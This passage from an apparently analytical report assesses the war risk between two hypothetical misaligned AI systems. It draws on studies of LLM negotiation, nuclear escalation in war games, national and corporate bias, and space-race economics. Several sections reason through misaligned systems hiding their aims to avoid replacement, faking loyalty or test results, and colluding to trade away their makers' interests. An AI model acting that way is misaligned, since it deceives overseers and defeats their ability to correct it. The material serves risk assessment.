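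These answers were unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Three models, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often when the prompt also described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a possible strategic nuclear strike. The answers also varied with the country a model was advising, which bears on whether systems inherit their makers' rivalry.

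The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, because a crisis involves many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each side independently had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, at least one side would use them in nearly half the games. A model that almost always shows restraint in a single decision could still be dangerous in a long dispute.

The benchmark also shows how a fixed list of options can hide a willingness to make a deal. In questions about arms control, the only choices were to cooperate or not, and two models declined about 70% of the time. Jensen and colleagues then repeated a few prompts with "none of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation. The theorems discussed earlier rely on conditional commitments to make efficient settlements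 possible, so an assessor should let agents write their own proposals.

### Negotiations over prices and contracts

AI agents almost always reach a deal when they can make a binding one. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations.

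The table compares three levels of model with ideal reasoners. The last column shows how much of the possible gain remained when the value of a deal shrank with every round.

| Negotiators | Reached a deal | Average rounds | Share of possible gain | Share if delay is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Strongest models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
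| Ideal reasoners | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The stronger models found better deals and made fewer mistakes. The weakest accepted a contract that would lose them money in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. But the strongest took the longest, so they did no better than the weakest when delay was costly. Their slowness would matter if A and B were already damaging each other while they talked, or if one was growing stronger.

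*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on haggling over a price. Each model faced a computer program instead of another AI agent, so the researchers knew whether a price existed that both sides would accept. When one existed, GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, reached a deal 52% of the time, and the other twelve did so at least 93% of the time. Those twelve captured between 52% and 69% of the available gain. When no such price existed, the models almost never made a deal.

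The models were worse at working out what the other side wanted. Over ten rounds, no frontier model became more accurate about its counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude taken together. Zhang and colleagues then gave some models the estimates that an ideal reasoner would have drawn from the negotiation so far. These estimates closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and the best possible ones, but giving it the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and attitude closed the whole gap. GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when given this information. If A were a system like Opus 4.7, proof of B's strength would help it much more than hints from B's behaviour.

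Agents may also have to divide something without talking, as in the demand game described earlier. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), models and people separately claimed items, and lost out when both sides claimed the same one. Two open models from OpenAI behaved much like cooperative players. The larger model avoided more clashes than the smaller, but longer reasoning didn't help.

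These results are encouraging, but agreements in the contract and price experiments were binding, so no agent could sign a deal and then attack. Walking away only meant getting nothing. The high agreement rates show that agents can find terms, but these experiments didn't test whether agents could keep a peace that nobody enforces.

### Cooperation that nobody enforces

Evidence about cooperation without enforcement is less reassuring. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length often failed to keep up contributions to a common fund, while ordinary models were more successful. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds.

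Cheating is a selfish player's best move in a single round, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, so these models may have reasoned correctly about that round. But they didn't sustain an arrangement that would have left them better off over many rounds.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested agents that had no incentive to cheat. Ten copies of the same model had tasks that required information held by the others. Sharing it carried no penalty, and the instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across eight models, general capability did not predict the result.

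Yadav and colleagues then automated half of the task at a time. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the best possible result, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and o3 only answered them, it reached 15%, so its problem was mostly a failure to share. A small payment for sharing helped models with this problem, and explicit instructions helped those that had trouble with the task itself. This failure among copies of one model is surprising, since copies seem the least likely to have conflicting goals. However, eight models are too few to rule out a link with capability, and all eight are now old.

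Cooperation can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play 10,000 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each lasting ten rounds. They multiplied every penalty by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change which choice is best, but it changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative".

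### Whether the ability to make peace will arrive in time

One reading of this evidence is that AI systems make fewer bargaining errors as they become more capable. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the share of missed deals fell from 3.2% for the weakest models to zero for the strongest. Every model newer than GPT-4o-mini also haggled far better than it did. If this trend continues, systems powerful enough to fight a major war would rarely overlook a settlement.

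The other reading is that bargaining is a separate skill, which training may neglect. The results on sharing information and on common funds support this, since models that were more capable or reasoned more were sometimes less cooperative. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but still escalated dramatically on the same turn.

Past war games don't settle the matter. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, review 2024 simulations in which Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, make decisions for invented nations. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The models in Payne's tournament used nuclear weapons far more often, but the rules were too different for this to show that newer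 models are more aggressive. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study of twelve models, in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices.

Training could plausibly favour the ability to do damage. Zhang and colleagues point out that mathematics and computer code allow automatic checks on answers, while negotiation has no such check of its own. Developers can use automatic checks to train a system repeatedly. Hacking is similar to coding in this respect because an attack either gets into the target or fails, whereas it may take years to learn whether a treaty was wise. One system can also launch an attack by itself, but mutual inspection or a jointly built successor requires both systems to have the necessary skills and to trust the result.

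However, developers won't ignore negotiation entirely. Liang and Xu report that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers. Researchers can also build practice opponents with known limits, as Zhang and colleagues did. This commercial training would teach a system to agree on terms quickly and get a good price. But courts enforce commercial contracts, so the system would learn little about keeping an agreement with a rival that could gain by breaking it.

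AI systems probably get better at finding terms as they become more capable, while their willingness to concede and to keep an unenforced deal probably depends more on how developers train them and what situation they are in. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, but the evidence for the second comes mostly from older models and small or unusual experiments. An assessor should therefore worry less that A and B will overlook the 0.6/0.4 split than that one of them will reject it under pressure or break it later.

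The risk of war also depends on the length of any gap between the two abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that A and B have one serious dispute a year, and that each dispute has a 5% chance of leading to war until both can make reliable agreements. The chance of war is then about 14% if the gap lasts three years and about 2.5% if it lasts six months. Faster progress in AI could shorten the gap, but it could also let one system pull ahead more suddenly, which would increase the risk of preventive war.

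### How to test a system

An assessor who has access to the systems, or to similar ones, can test them directly. The simplest test is to give two agents the dispute between A and B and let each propose any division, accept an offer or attack. Every division giving A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war, so if the agents fight, they have missed a deal.

The most useful measure is the share of disputes with a bargaining range that still end in war. An overall agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose an agent faces 100 disputes with a bargaining range and 100 without one. If it settles 95 of the first group and none of the second, its agreement rate is 47.5%, although it missed only 5% of the possible deals. An agent that settled all 200 would have an agreement rate of 100%, but it would have accepted 100 deals that were worse for at least one side than fighting.

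The assessor should then repeat the dispute under different conditions. The table lists the most important changes.

| Change | What a good bargainer would do | Why it needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every payoff by 1,000 | Behave as before | Han and colleagues found that this kind of change altered cooperation |
| Cut each side's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.01 | Settle, though the range is now only 0.02 wide | Weaker models tended to do worse when Zhang and colleagues used much narrower ranges |
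| Add a deadline and change nothing else | Settle before the deadline | GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive in Payne's games with deadlines |
| Change the opponent to a copy, a rival developer's model or an aggressive program | Settle with any opponent that will accept reasonable terms | The same scenario led to restraint or to nuclear threats, depending on which models played |
| Let either side attack after signing | Keep the deal if peace is worth more than attacking | The contract and price experiments made every deal binding |

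If an agent misses many deals, the assessor can use the method of Yadav and colleagues to find out why. The assessor could replace B with a program that offers a division clearly better for A than war. If A still attacks, the cause is something other than an inability to find terms. If A accepts such offers but never proposes one itself, practice or clearer instructions might help.

The assessor should also read the records of apparent failures. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a run of 30 negotiations in which the scoring program counted three failures. Two of these were agreements the program had missed. In one, the agents had settled on a split but never written the word "accept". Correcting the two errors raises the success rate from 90% to about 97%.

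Finally, the test needs many trials. If two agents avoid war in all 21 games, their true rate of missed deals could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would have to avoid war in about 300 games in a row. Even then, a misaligned system that recognised the test might settle every dispute to look safe, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

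## Ask whether the systems inherit their makers' rivalry

Suppose an American company built A and a Chinese company built B, and neither system shares its maker's aims. They could still end up on opposite sides of their makers' rivalry. Training might have left A with the goal of seeing China lose, which would be an inherited goal. Or A might have no such goal but run in American data centres that Chinese missiles could hit, which would be an inherited circumstance. A treaty can change where a system runs and which weapons it controls, but it can't easily change the system's goals. A system that wants its rival to lose will also accept fewer settlements.

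### Rivalry learned in training

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that states will demand AI that serves their own interests, and that the most powerful systems will come from states seeking more influence abroad. Such a state might train A on thousands of simulated wars against China. As with training by rank, A might come to value its opponent's losses for their own sake. It might do so without coming to care about Americans, in which case it would be both misaligned and hostile to China.

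If A and B each gave the other's payoff a weight of −0.25, the bargaining range would shrink from 0.2 to 0.12 under the earlier formula for spite. But A's hostility would apply to B only if A counted B as part of China. If B had overthrown its makers, A might see B as a useful ally.

### National bias in language models

In most tests, American and Chinese models don't lean in opposite directions, as they should if they took their makers' side. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 12 American and 12 Chinese models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, then swapped the nationalities of the user and the target. The odds of refusal were about 16% lower when a non-American user wanted to take power from the United States than when an American user wanted to take it from others. The researchers found no sign that this bias depended on the developer's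 country. The bias was also small. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points when they set the American side against the Chinese side.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) found a lean towards the West instead. The researchers compared four models' answers with baselines drawn largely from countries' votes in the UN Security Council. The models, including the Chinese-made Qwen3, portrayed China and Russia as more obstructive, and Britain, France and the United States as more supportive, than the baselines did. In one test, they falsely told the models that a permanent member had vetoed a resolution, and the models mostly blamed Russia. Russia's long record of vetoes makes that a reasonable guess, so this test is weak evidence of hostility to Russia.

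Jensen and colleagues gave models the same nuclear crises but varied the country they were advising. Across eight models, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, chose these options most often, but another Chinese model, ERNIE, chose them least. Models sometimes cited a state's own policy, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so some of the variation between countries may reflect what the models know about them. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) also found that models generally recommended uncooperative choices more often to Russia, China and India than to Britain and the United States.

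These leanings can change with details that shouldn't matter to a system with a settled goal. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* that models favoured particular countries' accounts of historical events, but that changing the participants' labels could strengthen the bias or lead a model to notice an inconsistency. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

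Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether the region of a conflict affects military decisions. The October study ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 with each of three American models. In each simulation, one model controlled all six nations for 14 turns, choosing three actions per nation each turn from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to strikes on hospitals. The scenario varied only in location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

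Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o chose 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Region made no detectable difference to these averages (p = 0.763, so if region had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about three-quarters of the time). Strikes on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armies (railway stations, for example), did differ between some regions. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini chose 82% more of these strikes in the Middle East and 56% more in Eastern Europe, and Llama chose 48% more in Eastern Europe.

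Drinkall left the nations unnamed so that the models' expectations about real countries wouldn't affect the results. The study therefore couldn't show whether a model would favour its maker's country. With ten simulations per model in each region, it could also have missed modest regional effects.

### Loyalty to a company

There is more evidence that models favour the companies that made them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism towards a model's own company) to 1 (total favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no significant favouritism. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google, rating a forecast about AI as less likely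 to come true when the post tagged Google.

Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have intended the favouritism, training might have produced it by accident, or a model might have developed its own goal of protecting its maker. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. At all four companies with a significant effect, the newest and most capable model showed the least favouritism, but it may also have been the best at recognising that it was being tested.

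*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) showed that a single line of instructions can redirect this loyalty. GPT-4o couldn't identify itself when the researchers used it through OpenAI's developer interface. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, it matched good and bad words in a way that favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured OpenAI 10% of the time. Models also favoured an invented company when the researchers gave them the identity of that company's invented model. Telling models to be neutral made little difference, so Lehr and colleagues doubt that the models were just playing a role.

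Biased answers are evidence of how a system would advise people, and bad advice could help start a war between rival makers. They are much weaker evidence that the system has a goal of helping its maker's side, because it gives up nothing by praising a country or company. The evidence would be stronger if the system repeatedly gave up something it wanted in order to help that side, whatever the language or instructions. Unbiased answers also prove little, since a system that wanted its rival to lose could hide that goal.

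### Weapons, data centres and the need to look loyal

Evidence that the systems inherit their makers' goals is therefore thin, and the circumstances they inherit seem a more likely source of conflict. Drinkall lists American contracts that already bring language models into military planning. Under the Thunderforge contract, for example, Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril are to develop a planning system with human oversight for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions.

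If A and B took over such systems, each might control weapons already aimed at the other's data centres. Each could then gain by striking first, even if it shared none of its maker's goals. They could agree to dismantle the weapons, but each would need to verify that the other had done so.

A also depends on its maker's computers and electricity. This gives A a reason to defend its maker's territory, but also to avoid a war there. If fighting would destroy data centres worth another 0.2 to A, its war value would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and the bargaining range would widen to 0.3–0.7. This dependence might not last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A system with several hosts would lose less if one were defeated.

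Human supervision could push A towards war. A misaligned system has reason to hide its aims while its makers can replace it, and it may have to obey an order to attack because a loyal system would. If A's makers give that order and A obeys, the war is worth 0.5 to it. If A stalls, it gets 0.6 from a settlement, unless its makers become suspicious and replace it, in which case it gets nothing. A does better by obeying if stalling carries more than a one-in-six chance of replacement. For B, which would get 0.4 from the settlement and 0.3 from war, the threshold is one in four. Two systems that both prefer peace could therefore fight to appear loyal. This reason to fight would disappear once humans could no longer replace them.

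### Why a system might trade its maker's position away

A system that doesn't share its maker's aims has no stake in its maker's quarrel. Suppose the two makers dispute an island that neither A nor B has any use for. A could advise the Americans to give up the island, and B could secretly give A some computers in return. The Americans would lose the island, but A would lose nothing it values, so it would accept very little in return. The rival systems in the AI 2027 scenario also make a deal that harms their makers.

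*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, compares rival AI systems to two colonial powers that hate each other and want the same tribe's land. The tribe tries to play them off against each other, but the colonisers talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, so they discover the scheme and make each other better offers than the tribe can. The post predicts that AI systems would have a similar advantage in negotiating with each other, and would wait until humans were no longer an obstacle before building a joint successor.

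This is a good argument that misaligned systems won't fight out of loyalty, but it assumes they can communicate. Makers who saw each other as enemies might keep their systems apart, and A would then know little about B beyond what American intelligence told it.

One reader of the post objects that misaligned systems are also misaligned with each other. Partly aligned systems might side with humanity, and the misaligned ones might unite against them only out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The reader thinks the Axis powers would almost certainly have turned on each other after winning. An alliance between A and B could likewise delay a war between them without preventing it.

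Today's models don't seem to favour other AI systems either. Martorell and colleagues found that the odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. More capable models were more biased against AI agents across requests to shift power. But these agents offered nothing in return, whereas B could offer A a share of the gains.

### When those who choose war don't bear its costs

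The earlier example of A and its developer showed that whoever decides on war may gain from it even if their side as a whole loses. This *agency problem* can also arise inside an AI system.

Suppose the part of A that runs its military operations also decides whether to fight. It controls half of A's resources in peacetime and would control 60% after a victory, but it would bear only a tenth of A's war losses.

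1. War is worth 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.35 to this part.
2. If a settlement gives A a share x, this part gets 0.5x, so it prefers peace only if x is more than 0.7.
3. B prefers war to any settlement that gives A more than 0.7, so no settlement satisfies both.

Peace would still be better for A as a whole. Under the 0.6/0.4 split, the rest of A would get 0.30, compared with 0.15 from war. It could give the military part 0.06 to accept the split and still have 0.24. War becomes likely if the military part doesn't trust the rest of A to keep its promise, or attacks before the rest can make an offer.

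Even copies of the same model may not act as one. Results from Lehr and colleagues suggest that copies with different instructions could favour different sides. A copy could also attack by mistake. Suppose 1,000 copies of A each control a weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of attacking without approval during a crisis. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one copy attacks is 63%. Copies probably tend to make the same mistakes, which would make an unapproved attack less likely but larger. In either case, B would have to guess whether A had meant to attack. An assessor should therefore find out how many parts of each system can start a war, and what each part would gain or lose from one.

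### How to tell inherited goals from inherited circumstances

The most useful tests change a system's circumstances and check whether its hostility remains.

| Test | If the rivalry is a goal | If it comes from circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the system that it works for the other side | It still favours its real maker's side | It favours the side it now works for |
| Move it to data centres in a neutral country | It remains hostile | It becomes less hostile |
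| Remove its weapons and standing orders | It looks for other ways to harm the rival | It loses interest in the rival |
| Offer it computers for betraying its maker | It refuses if the betrayal would help the rival | It accepts if it expects to get away with it |
| Let it harm the rival at its own expense | It may do so | It declines |

A system that is only pretending to be loyal could fake every result in the middle column. Suppose an assessor starts out 30% sure that A has inherited its maker's rivalry as a goal. Suppose also that a system with this goal would always refuse to betray its maker to B, while one without it would refuse 80% of the time because it suspected a test. If A refused, the assessor's estimate should rise only to about 35%. If A agreed to betray its maker, the assessor could rule the goal out.

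## Estimate what a race to settle space would waste

A and B could waste much of what they both want without attacking each other. The *cosmic commons* is the unowned matter and energy of space, open to whoever arrives first. If both systems want as much of it as possible, each has a reason to spend resources to arrive sooner, and much of that spending may only cancel out the other's. An assessor needs to estimate what share of the commons the race would waste, and whether the first to arrive could keep what it took.

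### Hanson's model of the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, used economic theory to model settlers spreading from star to star. A probe, or "seed", lands at an unoccupied star and builds a colony, which grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Nobody enforces property rights, so each star goes to the first seed that lands there. The frontier then develops as follows:

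1. Suppose each colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds and 2 survive to found new colonies. The number of frontier colonies doubles every generation.
2. Some colonies could launch sooner or send faster seeds, and lose more of them. As long as more than one seed per colony survives, this faster line of settlers still grows.
3. The faster line reaches the empty stars first and becomes the new frontier.
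4. This continues until going any faster would make the line die out. On average, only one of all the seeds from each colony then survives.

Settlers who value anything more than staying in front fall behind, whatever the first settlers wanted. Those who try to stay in front have reason to devote many resources to protecting their seeds. If the risk per light-year is constant and one seed in a trillion would survive a journey, protection that halved that risk would let one in a million survive.

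The model assumes that technology has stopped improving, that settlers' values vary or mutate, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to dominate. Hanson leaves property rights and coordination among colonies to later research, although these are what A and B would negotiate about.

Hanson doesn't estimate what share of resources the race would waste, though the paper's title suggests nearly all of them. The paper compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and mostly spares the "slow-burning trunks". Frontier settlers have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit, such as most of a star's light, so a slower wave of settlers could use them later. If only a millionth of all resources could be exploited quickly, the race would waste little.

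### A contest for one galaxy

A simple contest shows how a race could waste much more. Suppose, for illustration, that A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, and that each galaxy is worth 1. Each gets a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending, as in the earlier model of arms spending. If A spends a and B spends b, A ends up with 0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

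1. Spending slightly more gains A b/(a + b)² for each unit it spends, so A stops when b/(a + b)² equals 1.
2. B stops when a/(a + b)² equals 1, so a and b must be equal.
3. Replacing b with a gives 1/(4a) = 1, so each side spends 0.25.

Each side keeps 0.25 of the first galaxy and gets half of the second, so each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy, each would have had 1. The race therefore wastes a quarter of the two galaxies' combined resources. In general, n identical rivals together spend resources worth (n − 1)/n of the prize.

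| Rivals sharing the first galaxy | Each spends | Total spending | Share of both galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 45% |

The share lost depends on how large the prize is compared with what the rivals already own. If A and B competed for 100 galaxies instead of one, they would use up the whole first galaxy, half each, but lose less than 1% of the total. They could lose more if they used up everything they won at each stage to compete for the next. They would lose about half of the total if each stage were twice as large as the one before, and about 10% if each were ten times as large.

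The loss also depends on how much extra spending improves a side's odds. In the example, a side that doubles its spending doubles its odds. If doubling its spending improved the odds by only 7%, each side would spend 0.025, and the race would waste 2.5% of the two galaxies. Physics would largely determine which case a real race resembles more.

### What extra speed would buy

Rivals in a race could use more resources by sending faster probes. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) gives a formula for how heavy a probe must be to slow down at its destination using its own rocket. The table uses this formula to show the energy needed for a journey of 2.5 million light-years, roughly the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. The energy is given in units of mass, since mass is a form of energy.

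| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Energy to launch each kilogram of probe | Mass and energy used per kilogram delivered, with a perfect braking rocket | Arrives this long after light would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 kg | 10 kg | 278,000 years |
| 0.99 | 6.1 kg | 100 kg | 25,000 years |
| 0.999 | 21 kg | 1,000 kg | 2,500 years |
| 0.9999 | 70 kg | 10,000 kg | 250 years |

Launching a probe at 0.999 of light speed instead of 0.99 takes 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram, but shortens the journey by less than 1%. If the probe also carries its own braking fuel, the launch energy rises tenfold.

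This common objection to the idea that a race would use up most resources is incomplete. If the first to arrive takes everything, a one-day lead is enough. A might therefore use ten times as many resources to arrive 20,000 years before B, and B might then do the same.

Physical limits on speed are a better reason to expect the race to stop. The faster a probe travels, the harder dust grains hit it and the more the gas between the stars heats it. By Sandberg's calculation, a cube one metre wide would reach 1,800 K, about the melting point of iron, at 99.7% of light speed. A long, thin probe could go faster. Once both sides reach the limit, using more energy doesn't make their probes faster.

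Travelling at high speed may also use only a tiny share of the resources the expansion could reach, as Sandberg concludes. By Sandberg's figures, the mass and energy of one solar system could send thousands of tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed.

Sandberg identifies two situations in which it could still be rational to spend any amount of resources. One is a route so dangerous that a side must send huge numbers of probes for one to survive. The other is a race at the speed limit, in which each probe is another chance to arrive first. If all the probes leave together and arrive at random times, A's chance of arriving first equals its share of the probes, just as in the contest for one galaxy. But if A launches a day before B and travel times vary by only an hour, sending extra probes doesn't help B.

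A and B might also be unable to burn resources fast enough to waste most of them. If they powered the race with all of a star's light for a million years, they would use only a ten-thousandth of what it emits in 10 billion years. To waste much more, they would need a quick way to turn the star's mass into energy.

Hanson's selection effect may not have time to work either. It requires many generations of settlers, which Sandberg contrasts with an earlier proposal in which one civilization sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy and the colonies there settle the surrounding stars. An AI system could also use error-correcting codes to copy its goals into each probe, which would leave little variation for selection to act on.

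A system doesn't have to value expansion for its own sake to keep up. It could race at full speed and begin pursuing its own goal only once nothing was left to claim. If carrying instructions for this slowed its probes by one part in a trillion, they would arrive about four days late after travelling 10 billion light-years.

One commenter in a forum discussion of Hanson's model had once thought it was probably right, but later lowered their estimate of the chance that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources to about 30%. That seems high for a race that depends only on speed. It is more reasonable if it includes the chance that rivals would keep sending probes to outnumber each other at every star, which nobody seems to have modelled in detail.

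### How the richer side could take everything

A race could divide space out of proportion to each side's resources. Sandberg shows that if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the richer group can send a slightly faster probe to every place the poorer one chooses. If A had 60% of the resources and B had 40%, A could take everything.

B could respond by sending fewer, faster probes to the most valuable places. A could do the same and still arrive first, but it would have to leave other places to B, at least for a while. B would also have a chance wherever both sides reached the speed limit. Secrecy would also help B, because A can't outrun a probe it doesn't know about.

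Leaving first isn't always best, though. On a trip of a billion light-years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it makes a probe faster by just a billionth of the speed of light. Gathering nearby resources first can also help. In Sandberg's example, one group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years if it went directly, but only 214 if it first took over nearby resources.

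However, the richer group could have gathered nearby resources too. If both sides understood this, they would compete for the closest resources first. A comment on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that whoever starts the first Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around a star, would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage. If so, the most important part of the race might happen in our own solar system.

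### Whether a rival could attack a settled region

If A could easily conquer what B had settled, B would gain less by arriving first. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that the defender would have the advantage in a war between two equally advanced galaxies. Wiblin, who presented Millidge's argument for 80,000 Hours, suggests that it could matter for decisions in the relatively near future. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review, raises nine objections to the argument but accepts that its conclusion is probably right. The evidence differs for each of the three main weapons.

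**Lasers** give no warning, because the beam arrives as soon as any light that could reveal it. A beam carrying the entire output of a star like the Sun would take about a week to deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart. But light spreads out as it travels, so a beam needs a very wide source to stay narrow. The review says the source would have to be 100 billion to 1 trillion kilometres across, instead of the roughly 1,000 kilometres Millidge assumed.

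The review's own formula gives a different answer. An infrared laser with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre would need a source about 10¹¹ metres across to hit a spot with a radius of 300 kilometres from 2.5 million light-years away. Millidge's figure of 1,000 kilometres is therefore still too small by a factor of 100,000. But the required width is less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so an advanced civilization might be able to build such a source.

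The review also objects that the parts of a galaxy-wide laser array couldn't coordinate during a battle. An array of the necessary size wouldn't have this problem, since light would cross it in about five minutes.

Aiming is harder, because an attacker sees its target where it was when the light left, and its beam then takes just as long to get there. The table is for a habitat that has changed its velocity by one metre per second in an unknown direction and a beam with a radius of 300 kilometres, with gravity left out.

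| Distance to the target | Age of the attacker's information when the beam arrives | How far the habitat could have moved | Shots needed to cover the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour | 2 hours | 7 km | 1 |
| 4 light-years | 8 years | 250,000 km | About 700,000 |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 160 billion km | About 280 quadrillion |

Between galaxies, lasers therefore seriously threaten only targets that can't move unpredictably, such as planets and structures tied to a star. The review notes that scattered habitats still give off heat. This would let an attacker see where they used to be, but not where they will be when the beam arrives.

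Millidge also suggests hiding behind a large black hole. The review rightly objects that gravity bends light around the hole, so an attacker could aim to one side and still hit the target.

**Fast projectiles** can correct their aim as they approach, so they are a greater danger to moving habitats. But they travel slower than light, so a defender who saw the launch would have time to prepare. For a projectile launched from 2.5 million light-years away at 90% of light speed, that would be about 278,000 years.

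The defender only has to push the projectile off course and stop it from correcting its aim, not destroy it. The review estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile enough to miss a target 100 kilometres wide would take about 10²⁰ joules. That is roughly a millionth of the 10²⁶ or so joules the projectile carries, though the review presents it as a problem for the defender. Splitting the projectile into fragments wouldn't change this ratio much, since lighter fragments are easier to deflect, but it would give the defender more objects to find.

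Late detection is the bigger problem. The review assumes the defender has about 4,000 seconds to deflect the projectile, the time it takes to travel one light-hour. But if the defender first sees the projectile at that distance, the light takes 3,600 seconds to arrive, leaving only 400. An outpost one light-year away would give about 40 days' warning. The defender's advantage therefore depends mainly on having enough distant sensors, and a cold, dark projectile might still go undetected.

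**Invasion ships** have to slow down. By Sandberg's formula, a fusion-powered ship travelling at 90% of light speed would have to weigh about 240,000 tonnes at launch for every tonne it delivered. The review objects that a magnetic sail could slow a ship without fuel, but adds that the sail would give off visible radiation. Either way, the defender would probably see the ship coming, and the invaders would have to build industry where the defender already had it.

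Sandberg gives another reason not to invade. A defender about to lose could destroy its resources instead of letting the attacker have them. An attacker that wanted those resources would then have used up some of its own on the invasion and gained nothing. But this wouldn't deter a spiteful attacker.

The case for defence is therefore strong between equally advanced, well-prepared galaxies. It is much weaker for a new colony with few sensors, or for a system that relies on large structures around stars. The review also objects that assuming two equal sides makes the argument circular, since one side would usually be stronger. That objection matters for A and B, who would begin in the same solar system, where a single laser shot could cover everywhere a slow-moving target might be. Defence between galaxies wouldn't protect either of them from an attack before they left.

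Some weapons might also be impossible to defend against. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, warns of dangers that could destroy a galaxy. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light. The risk would grow with the number of independent settlements. If each of 10,000 settlements had a one in 100,000 chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 10%. Nobody knows whether these disasters are possible, but an assessor should consider them separately from ordinary war.

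### Why agreements would have to come before launch

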